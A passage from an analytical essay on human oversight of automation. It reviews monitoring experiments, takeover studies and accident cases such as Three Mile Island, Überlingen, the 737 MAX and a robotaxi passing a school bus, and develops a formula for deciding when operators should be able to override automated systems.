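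The experiment was also small, with eight crews. Even if all eight caught a fault, the true miss rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, so a designer can't learn from a sample that size whether crews miss one fault in ten or one in a hundred. The crews also met a valve fault in every scenario, so after the first they had reason to expect another. Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so nobody can tell whether the automation brought a benefit to weigh against any drawbacks.

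Given these objections, the experiment failed to find the trade-off but did not rule it out. The same applies to the other realistic studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cite. For example, they list an experiment with 20 air traffic controllers as showing no effect. Compared with working without an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft, the controllers did better with it when it worked and somewhat worse when it was unreliable, but the second difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

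There are still good reasons to expect licensed crews to differ from students. They know how the plant should behave, so they can recognize a wrong reading before any alarm sounds. They also work in teams, so one member can notice what another misses. But the Halden crews were following a procedure and had no separate task competing for their attention, and complacency is most common when people have such a task. It is therefore unclear whether training protected the crews from complacency or whether their task made it less likely.

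Workload does seem to behave as expected in realistic settings. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) compared three levels of automation in railway signalling. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and at the highest level performance varied least between people. But the disruption was to the timetable rather than the automation, so these results can't settle the dispute about recovery.

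In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more broadly that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. If so, laboratory results are a poor guide to a power plant, but a result from one simulated plant is also a poor guide to another plant or to a fleet of drones.

### What counts as a failure

Both sides now agree that experiments have used too narrow a range of failures. Skraaning and Jamieson distinguish three kinds:

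- In an elementary failure, the automation itself loses a function, for instance because its power fails.
- In a systemic failure, the automation may work exactly as designed but with a wrong sensor reading, or in conditions its designers did not plan for.
- In an interaction breakdown, the design misleads the operator, for instance by changing mode without making this clear.

The autothrottle problem near Amsterdam was both a systemic failure and an interaction breakdown. Such failures are harder to monitor for than a loss of power because the automation keeps running and may appear to be working normally.

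Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review by Kanaan and Donmez that sorted the failures in driving experiments into these categories. Interaction breakdowns appeared in 82 studies, 22 included takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused, and only two included a systemic failure. Experimenters have therefore learned much less about a car that acts on a false reading than about a car that hands control back.

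Shayne Loft, a psychologist whom Skraaning and Jamieson also quote, describes another limitation of these experiments, including his own. Experimenters usually schedule a fixed number of random failures. People at work can learn that a sensor is less reliable in rain, for example, and watch it more closely then. Laboratory participants often have no such pattern to learn, which may make human monitoring look worse than it is. But several failures in an hour keep participants unusually alert, which may make monitoring look better than it is.

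### Taking back control of a car

Drivers of partly automated cars are the least trained monitors, and often have the least time. In takeover studies, researchers usually sound an alarm and measure how long the driver takes to steer, brake or switch the automation off. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported that 26 people in a motorway simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent, and were slower when they had a secondary task.

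A larger analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues in 2019 covered 129 studies. The average takeover took a little under three seconds, but averages for different conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once in the experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task.

A designer can't allow just three seconds for drivers to take over, because that is an average. Some drivers take longer, and much of the variation comes from the situation. Regaining control also takes longer than touching the wheel. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

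A takeover time that starts with an alarm measures how quickly people respond after the automation has detected a problem, not how well they monitor the automation. If the automation fails without detecting the failure, the driver has to notice the problem before responding.

A test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, published in 2018, came closer to this case. After about half an hour in a car with highly reliable automation, drivers met an obstacle that the car did not avoid. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks where drivers are looking would not have detected any lapse in their monitoring.

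Results on everyday attention are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more. Even if the findings agreed, the crashes on the test track show that where drivers look isn't enough to establish whether they can usefully monitor the automation.

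### Supervising several machines

One person who supervises several vehicles or reactors faces a further problem, which is that two of them may need attention at once. Suppose that each car in a fleet asks for help twice an hour and that each request takes a minute on average. These numbers are invented. With *n* cars, the supervisor is busy for a fraction ρ = *n*/30 of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length in the way that standard queueing models assume, then

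average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes

Ten cars keep the supervisor busy a third of the time, and the average wait is 30 seconds. Doubling the fleet to 20 cars quadruples the average wait to two minutes. At 30 cars, the queue grows without limit. If a shared problem such as a storm stops ten cars at once, the last waits nine minutes.

Faults that don't trigger a request take longer to find. If the supervisor looks at ten screens in turn for six seconds each, an average of 30 seconds passes before they look at a faulty car. If they recognise the fault only half the time, the average delay is 90 seconds. So even an alert supervisor of ten cars can't prevent a crash three seconds away, but they could probably notice that cars keep stopping at one flooded junction. They are better placed to notice such unplanned conditions than the driver of any one car, who would see only one stop.

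Experiments with several reactors are at an early stage. *Evaluation of a Basic Principle SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research* describes a 2019 study in which two former control-room operators, tested one at a time, ran a simulator of multiple small modular reactors (SMRs) through increasingly complex scenarios. Two participants are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the study's aim was to find out whether the simulator, an educational tool from the International Atomic Energy Agency, was suitable for research on monitoring, priorities and staffing.

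Alivisatos (2023), in *Evaluating Remote Operations for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control*, used a simplified simulator to study one control room running two plants. The scenarios included starting both plants and losing the water supply that removes heat. She stresses that remote operation will need suitable training, good communication and careful management of workload. To decide how many plants one operator may supervise, a regulator would also need to know how often an operator busy with one plant misses a fault in another, and how long the missed fault goes unnoticed.

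Some military experiments have tested people directing several unmanned aircraft, including one that Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell ran in 2007. Jamieson and Skraaning count it among the realistic studies with no trade-off. Participants who could only veto the computer's plans tended to do worse (p = 0.07), especially when they had to replan often. But each level of automation had only three participants, too few to justify a staffing rule whatever the result.

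### Giving work back to the monitor

If people lose track because they have too little to do, giving some of the work back to them might help. Parasuraman, Molloy and Mustapha Mouloua tested this in 1996 with an engine-monitoring task like the one in the 1993 experiment. Some participants had to watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a long automated period. After the automation resumed, they were better at catching failures than people who had relied on it throughout.

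For nuclear power, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the wider evidence for the NRC in *Adaptive Automation*. They found that adaptive automation, which reassigns work according to how the operator is coping, generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They also found, from limited research, that it helped operators recognise and recover from failures. Systems worked better when they followed the etiquette of a human crew, for instance in how they interrupted.

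Adaptive automation can have two opposite aims. It can take work away from an operator who has too much to do, or keep an operator engaged by giving work back when little is happening. Evidence that taking work away improves performance doesn't show that giving it back keeps people ready for a failure years later. O'Hara and Higgins also list a need for adaptive systems in actual operation among the gaps in research, and found few guidelines for designing them.

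Returning work to the operator can't help with every function. A plant owner wouldn't ask an operator to take over the automatic shutdown for practice, but could let the operator control power output by hand while the shutdown system stays active. This would maintain some skills and show the operator how the plant behaves. The owner would still need a simulator to give the operator practice in recognising a faulty shutdown signal.

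If the automation decides when to hand work back to the operator, the operator may also lose track of whether they or the automation is doing it. A fixed timetable, such as manual control at the start of each shift, would be less sophisticated than a system that measures the operator's attention, but much easier to understand.

### Does the power to act change how people watch?

Most of these studies vary the amount of work people do. Who holds final authority is a separate variable, and it might affect attention for several reasons.

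People may look less carefully if looking can't change anything. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *a* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it reveals a problem, *a* is the chance that the monitor's response prevents the harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *c* is the cost of neglecting something else. An operator with no way to act or call anybody has an *a* of zero, and no practical reason to look. People don't do this calculation at work, but they do learn which of their efforts make a difference. A monitor who can call someone with the power to act still has a reason to watch, provided that the calls get results.

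An operator who can control a system also learns about it by acting on it. A pilot who moves the controls feels how the aircraft responds, while an observer has only the displays. But having an override could also make monitoring worse, because the operator may concentrate on the few readings that would justify using it, while someone without an override may take a wider view.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. Under partial automation, a computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer did everything. Pilots responded faster to what they were monitoring when they kept the final decision, although their tracking error also differed between the two conditions.

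A pilot who has to decide whether to fire must follow the target, so the difference may come from having a task to do rather than from having final authority. This limits the support the result gives to keeping final authority with operators. The comparison between degrees of automation in the nuclear experiment has the same problem, since the crews with less automation carried out more of the procedure themselves.

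### An experiment that would settle it

An experimenter could separate the effects of a monitor's authority from those of the monitor's tasks by giving every participant the same automation, displays and duties, and telling them all to press one button if anything seemed wrong. Only the button's effect would differ. It would open an override for one group, call a person who could act for another, and only make a record for a third. Participants would know what their button did, and all would receive the same reward for a correct report.

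The automation would then have to work faultlessly for a long time, preferably several weeks, before a single failure. A second failure would be less informative because participants would expect it. Some participants should see the automation lose a function, some should see it act on a false reading, and others should see it work correctly while the equipment it controls breaks down. Half of each group should have other work to do, since this seems to affect complacency so much.

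The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. The experimenter would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50% in the share who notice the failure, and more to compare the kinds of failure separately. No nuclear programme could spare that many licensed operators for one simulated failure each. The NRC has run three large experiments to develop a way of using novices for research on common control-room tasks, and a similar method could work here. Trained novices could fill the large groups, and a smaller set of licensed crews could show whether professionals behave the same way. Eye tracking during the uneventful weeks would provide far more data than one failure per person, although, given the test-track crashes, a glance should not be counted as a detection.

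Showing that there is no difference would require an even larger sample. With 90 people in each group, identical detection rates would still leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way, and reducing this to 5 points would take more than 700 people per group. If people who could only make a record noticed clearly fewer failures than those with an override, removing the override would also mean that more failures go unnoticed. If people who could call for help did as well as those with an override, a designer could give the automation final authority and still have a useful observer.

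## Does human intervention add safety or remove it

Noticing a failure makes a system safer only if the operator does something useful about it. Investigators have documented operators who stopped automation that was acting correctly, and others who struggled to stop automation that was acting wrongly. Because there are cases on both sides, listing them won't settle whether the operator or the automation should have final authority. But the cases do show what an override has to achieve and how much time an operator has.

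| Case | Was the automation right? | Who could overrule whom | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Operators could throttle or stop the emergency cooling | Over an hour and a half |
| Überlingen collision, 2002 | Yes | Pilots could ignore the collision avoidance system, which could not move the controls | 36 seconds |
| F-16 in a dive, 2016 | Yes | The system could take the controls, and the pilot could override it | Under 4 seconds |
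| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No | Pilots could counter the system or cut power to the motor it used | Seconds for each action, minutes overall |
| Qantas Flight 72, 2008 | No | Pilots could not cancel the command while it lasted | About 2 seconds |
| Robotaxi at a school bus, 2026 | Yes | A remote worker could clear the car to proceed | The car could have kept waiting |

### People who stopped or ignored correct automation

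At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a fault early on 28 March 1979 stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve appeared closed on the control room panel because the indicator light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position. After about two minutes, the falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps. Less than three minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and throttled the flow from the other.

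The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. The level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. Nobody closed off the coolant leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

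The core stayed covered for more than an hour and a half, so the operators had time to change their minds, but they needed a reason to doubt their diagnosis. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back injection after a relief valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors recommended clearer instructions, but these never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

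In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let operators keep the override but told plants of this design to leave automatically started injection running until specified conditions, such as coolant well below its boiling point, showed that stopping was safe. Operators could no longer stop a pump because of the pressuriser level alone.

The Lake Constance collision, which happened near the town of Überlingen, allowed the people involved much less time. Both aircraft carried the same collision avoidance system, TCAS, which can command one to climb and the other to descend. The official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

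- **21:34:42.** TCAS alerts both crews to traffic.
- **21:34:49.** The controller in Zurich instructs the Tupolev to descend.
- **21:34:56.** The Tupolev's pilot pushes the control column forward. In the same second, TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing 757 to descend.
- **21:34:59.** A copilot with no official duties on the flight points out the command to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down.
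- **21:35:02.** The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the column, and the descent stops getting steeper.
- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats his instruction. Two seconds later, the pilot pushes the column forward again.
- **21:35:24.** TCAS commands the Tupolev to increase its climb, and the copilot calls this out too.
- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller didn't know he was contradicting TCAS because it does not send its commands to the ground (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006, *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*). The 757's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision. The controller was also working alone at night, a practice his employer's management had tolerated for years.

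Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet, and they collided at 34,890. If the 757 had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would also have missed each other. Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan could have worked, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Letting each crew choose which to follow was therefore dangerous, even though neither choice would necessarily have caused a collision.

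The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It wrote in its report, quoted by FlightGlobal, that the philosophy behind TCAS allows only one procedure after a command, which is to follow it. The International Civil Aviation Organization made this explicit in 2003, telling pilots to follow the command even if a controller says otherwise. According to the aviation safety group OPSGROUP, pilots may still override a command if following it would result in something more dangerous, such as a stall or a collision with terrain.

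### How often pilots follow the command

Radar data suggest that pilots often respond to TCAS commands too slowly or too weakly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examined a year of recordings from Europe's busiest airspace. It assessed 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds and measured how fast each aircraft was climbing or descending afterwards.

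By the industry's published standard, 37.9% of pilots complied after 8 seconds and 55.1% after 12. But even a pilot who responds exactly as expected narrowly fails the 8-second test. The usual pilot model allows five seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. At that acceleration, an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

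Michalski and Drozdowski therefore used another method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. They found that 55.0% of pilots were complying fully after 8 seconds and 53.7% after 12. Another 31.4% and 28.4%, respectively, were moving the right way but not strongly enough. So about 86% had started a useful response after 8 seconds. The other 14% is not far from an earlier estimate that pilots fail to follow about 11% of commands.

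OPSGROUP reported that 34% of aircraft had manoeuvred in the wrong direction. That figure is probably too high, because it appears to come from the stricter method, which Michalski and Drozdowski suspect of overcounting opposite responses. The rate under their other method was about 5% for commands to climb or descend. Full compliance with those commands was still poor, never exceeding 33% by either method.

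The study didn't examine why pilots failed to comply, so it can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a slow or timid response. Some pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight, and others may have lacked practice. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and contain 1,256 first commands, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about once a decade.

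Pilots can also disable the protection by accident. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% had TCAS in a mode that warns of traffic but never commands a manoeuvre. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of those crews had selected the wrong mode. On 1.4% of flights, TCAS wasn't working at all.

One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, as an Airbus function does. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment in which pilots complied with commands for an average of 96.6% of their duration, but complied throughout in only 68% of runs. Training helped. Automatic execution increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Perhaps some pilots took over when they saw their aircraft heading towards the traffic. If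 so, automating the response doesn't remove the problem of trust, because the pilot can still override it.

### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 *g* and then returns control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in a United States Air Force magazine, describes how the system rescued a student who lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor repeatedly radioed the order to recover. The system acted when the aircraft was less than four seconds from impact. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* appears to describe the same flight, and adds that the student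 regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

No warning could have helped an unconscious pilot in those seconds. But fighter pilots also fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them away from the ground would be useless and possibly dangerous. The designers therefore set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system waits until the last moment, when a pilot in control would already have turned away. The order of priorities implies that the system should sometimes risk failing to prevent a crash to avoid intervening unnecessarily.

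Meeting the second requirement depends on how people use the aircraft. In a test of one version for light aircraft, the system activated unnecessarily on over 30% of flights, especially near airports, where pilots routinely fly close to the ground.

The F-16 version performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight tests without a failure. If those tests were independent and representative, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.2%. The system has also saved pilots in service since 2014. Shapiro reported four by 2016, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12, and Lockheed Martin counts 13. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but the saves are fairly easy to believe because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot has few other ways to survive.

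The pilot can override Auto GCAS. This doesn't reduce safety when the pilot is unconscious, because an unconscious pilot won't use the override. A conscious but disoriented pilot might cancel a correct recovery, but a pilot who can see that the stored map is wrong might need to cancel an unnecessary one. None of these sources reports how many unnecessary activations have occurred in service or how often pilots use the override.

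### When the automation acted on false data

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a falsely high reading soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

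The pilots had final authority on paper. They could counter each push from MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, or use two other switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing assumed they would respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail 0.27 degrees a second, so the tail would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reach the 2.5-degree limit in just over nine. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. American investigators later found that Boeing's tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

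If a pilot countered a push, MCAS could start another five seconds later. The captain of the Lion Air flight countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who responded less strongly. Even a reliable response can fail when a pilot has to repeat it many times. If a pilot had a hypothetical 95% chance of countering each push properly, the chance of doing so 20 times in a row would be 36%.

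A day earlier, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut power to the motor and completed the flight. An extra pilot in the cockpit may have helped. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing changed MCAS in three ways before the MAX returned to service in 2020. The system now compares two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. The first change makes a wrong intervention less likely, and the other two limit its effect if the pilots are slow to respond.

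An override also has to work through the control the pilot expects to use. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS. Sheridan and Nadler describe a similar problem in an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The pilots had accidentally engaged the autopilot's mode for abandoning a landing, and they pushed the column forward to continue their descent. This would have disconnected the autopilot on other aircraft, but in that mode the A300's autopilot stayed on and kept adjusting the tail to raise the nose until the pilots lost control. Pressing the disconnect button would have given them authority at once.

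Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with hard protection, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in angle of attack. The flight control computers filtered such spikes, but two arrived at an interval the filter couldn't handle. The computers reacted as though the aircraft were about to stall and pitched it down. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It pitched down again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many when they hit the ceiling.

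An override would have done little for the passengers, because most of the harm came in the first moments, before a pilot could have diagnosed the fault and cancelled the command. Airbus instead changed how the computers filtered the data. But if the false command had continued near the ground, the pilots' inability to cancel it could have been fatal. Sheridan and Nadler also describe a Boeing 777 flight from Australia to Malaysia on which faulty software supplied incorrect speed and acceleration data. The aircraft climbed 3,000 feet, and the pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The aircraft then dived and climbed again before the pilot regained control.

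The accidents at Three Mile Island and on the Boeing 737 MAX have a similar cause. The operators at Three Mile Island relied on a misleading water-level reading, and the MAX's flight control software, MCAS, relied on a misleading angle-of-attack reading. Giving final authority to the automation at Three Mile Island, or to the pilots on the MAX, might have helped, but so might checking each reading against another before acting on it.

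### The driverless car and the school bus

A robotaxi has no driver, but a remote assistant can still override its cautious choices. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an official account by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes how an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was loading children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, while three other vehicles passed the bus.

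The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No" after a fourth vehicle had passed. The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. NTSB describes this information as preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause, but its account includes the wrong answer.

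The car's first decision was correct, and the person who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty made the car less safe. The car was still driving itself, but its software treated that person's answer as enough reason to move. A more cautious design could have kept the car waiting while its cameras still detected flashing lights, or sent the question to a second person before the car passed a vehicle that might be a school bus.

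The automation also made this kind of mistake. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin school officials counted at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke the law around school buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but the incidents continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March 2026. A remote assistant can't correct an error when the car's software assigns high confidence to the wrong decision and so doesn't request help.

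Remote workers may be more useful when they have time and a different kind of task. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### When to permit an override

These cases suggest a calculation. Suppose that the automation has intervened, and let

- *q* be the chance that the intervention is wrong,
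- *h* be the chance that the operator overrides it if it is wrong, and
- *f* be the chance that the operator overrides it if it is correct.

Assume for now that an override always decides the outcome, and that cancelling a correct intervention does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place. Without an override, a fraction *q* of interventions ends in harm. With one, the fraction is *q*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*)*f*, since some wrong interventions remain and the operator cancels some correct ones. A designer should therefore permit the override if

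*qh* > (1 − *q*)*f*

which is the same as *q* > *f*/(*f* + *h*).

With invented values of *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.02, the threshold is 0.02/0.72, or about 2.8%. If 1% of interventions are wrong, then in 10,000 interventions the operators correct 70 wrong ones but cancel 198 correct ones, so the override does more harm than good. If 5% are wrong, they correct 350 and cancel 190, and the override is worth having.

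| Chance of overriding a wrong intervention (*h*) | Chance of overriding a correct one (*f*) | Permit the override if the share of wrong interventions exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 2.0% |

These numbers are also invented. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *f* to *h*, so making operators bolder doesn't lower it if their cancellations of correct and incorrect interventions increase in the same proportion. Training or a better display lowers the threshold only if it helps operators tell correct interventions from incorrect ones.

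The harms are rarely equal. If a wrong intervention left in place does harm *W*, and cancelling a correct one does harm *C*, the condition becomes

*qhW* > (1 − *q*)*fC*

In the earlier braking example, about 91% of the computer's interventions were wrong. If a false braking does 2% as much harm as an accident, drivers should have an override if they are at least about five times as likely to cancel a false braking as a correct one. An override isn't automatically justified by the large number of false brakings, because most of them do little damage.

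For the school bus, suppose that wrongly clearing the car to pass does 1,000 times as much harm as leaving it waiting unnecessarily. Suppose also that remote assistants correctly release 98% of cars that have stopped without reason and wrongly release 1% of those that have stopped for a real bus. Letting one assistant release the car would then make sense only if more than about 91% of stops were unnecessary. A second check that reduced wrong releases to 0.1% would lower that threshold to about 51%.

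An override also doesn't always decide the outcome. An operator may only have to stop a pump to cancel a correct action, but a pilot correcting a wrong one may also have to undo its effects, which the Ethiopian crew couldn't do after cutting the power. A designer should therefore multiply *h* by the chance that an override of a wrong intervention comes in time to work, and *f* by the chance that cancelling a correct one does lasting damage. On Qantas Flight 72, the chance of overriding the initial pitch-down in time was close to zero.

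*q* also changes from one moment to the next. MCAS might have looked reliable when averaged over all flights, but after the sensor failed on the Lion Air aircraft, every activation was wrong. An average could therefore justify hard protection that would be disastrous on a particular flight. The designer can avoid this by making the automation give up authority when its sensors disagree. The rule after Three Mile Island restricted the operators instead, reducing *f* by requiring them to meet stated conditions before they stopped a safety system.

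Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) offers a related method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It calculates an expected value for each from their chances of a miss and a false alarm, the chance that a failure occurs, and the costs and benefits of correct and incorrect decisions. The one with the higher expected value is the better detector. Unlike the override formula, this comparison includes failures that the automation misses.

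An invented example shows how the two calculations fit together. Of a million situations, 1,000 are dangerous, and a false alarm does 2% as much harm as a miss.

| Who decides | Dangerous situations missed or wrongly cancelled | False alarms acted on | Total harm, in equivalent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 200 | 999 | 220 |
| Automation alone | 50 | 9,990 | 250 |
| Automation, with human override | 69 | 4,995 | 169 |

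The person alone misses 20% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe situations. The automation misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 1%. The person does slightly better in a direct comparison. But letting the automation act first, with an operator who cancels half of its false alarms and 2% of its correct ones, is better than either alone. This combination might not be better with a worse operator, so the designer has to measure how people behave when they review the automation's decision. Their performance alone is a poor substitute, since during review they may defer to the automation or rely on the same faulty reading.

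### What accident files leave out

Most of what engineers know about overrides comes from accidents, which makes *h* and *f* hard to estimate. In the earlier example, 5% of 10,000 interventions are wrong, and operators catch 70% of the wrong ones and cancel 2% of the correct ones. The accident file would contain 150 cases in which the automation was wrong and nobody stopped it, and 190 in which an operator stopped it when it was right. Someone who saw that operators caused 56% of these accidents might recommend removing the override. But the file would omit the 350 wrong interventions that operators corrected, because none of them led to an accident. Removing the override would increase accidents from 340 to 500.

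The same file could come from operators who never help. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 interventions are wrong, the operators catch none of them, and they cancel 190 correct ones. The file again contains 150 cases of one kind and 190 of the other, but removing the override would now reduce accidents from 340 to 150. The file doesn't contain the evidence needed to distinguish these two situations.

The Lion Air flight on the day before the crash is a rare visible example of a successful override. Few people outside the airline would have heard of it if the crash hadn't followed. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 failures and concluded that most came from poor design of the interaction between people and machines, not from random faults in either. Their review is useful to designers, but a collection of failures can't show how often the same designs worked.

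The file also leaves out successes by the automation. Qantas Flight 72 was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, so such false commands were extremely rare. But *q* compares false commands with all the protection's interventions, so estimating it also requires a count of the times the protection correctly prevented a stall. Auto GCAS's developers do count its saves but, in the sources above, don't give the number of unnecessary activations.

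The Air Force halted the Auto GCAS programme in the 1990s, partly because of an analysis of accident data. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis in 2003 and told Shapiro that it "did not have denominators". After checking the accident reports and adding the hours flown, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical failure. His findings helped to revive the programme.

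Flying hours are enough to compare the rates of different kinds of accident, but estimating *h* and *f* requires a record of every intervention, including those that ended well. For each one, an analyst needs to know:

- what the automation detected and did,
- whether and when the operator overrode it,
- whether the automation was right, according to evidence from other sensors or a later reconstruction, and
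- what would probably have happened without the override.

Airlines already record much of this. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, guidance from the airlines' trade association, IATA, explains how to measure responses to TCAS using routine flight data. These data are more precise than the radar recordings that Michalski and Drozdowski used, which update only every four seconds, but the pair say that commercial, legal and logistical obstacles prevent researchers from obtaining most of them. Crew reports could explain why a pilot refused a command, though crews are more likely to report a good decision than an embarrassing one.

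The hardest step is deciding whether the automation was right. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot early may never know what it would have done next. Analysts can simulate the rest of the flight without the override, but the result will depend on their assumptions about everyone else's actions. They should judge whether the automation was right before they learn whether the operator intervened, because knowing could bias them. Some cases will remain unclear, and analysts should report how much the estimates change if they classify those cases differently.

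Robotaxi companies can do this more easily, because their cars record video and every exchange with a remote assistant. A company could have a second person answer a random sample of the same questions without seeing the original answers. If it found no mistakes in 3,000 independent answers that released a car, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such answers was wrong. It would also have to check a sample of cases where the car didn't ask for help, to find out how often it should have. The wrong answer in Austin shows that a remote assistant can make a car less safe, but without such samples nobody outside the company can tell how often assistants do so, or how often they prevent a mistake.

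## Who answers when the machine decided

The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin hurt nobody. If it had hit a child, a court might have looked at the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer, the engineers who let the car proceed on a single answer, or the company that employed them. The assistant had authority over one decision but not over the software, the staffing or the wording of the question.

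Billings held that responsibility requires authority. When operators are responsible for outcomes they lack the authority to control, a designer can give them more power, or a legislature can relieve them of liability. A legislature can also keep them liable as an incentive to take care.

### Power, relief or deterrence

The best argument for letting the operator override the automation is that an override can prevent harm, while liability mostly settles who pays afterwards. An operator who expects to answer for an accident also has a strong motive to use the override well. But if the operator can't act in time, having an override adds to their responsibility without making anyone safer.

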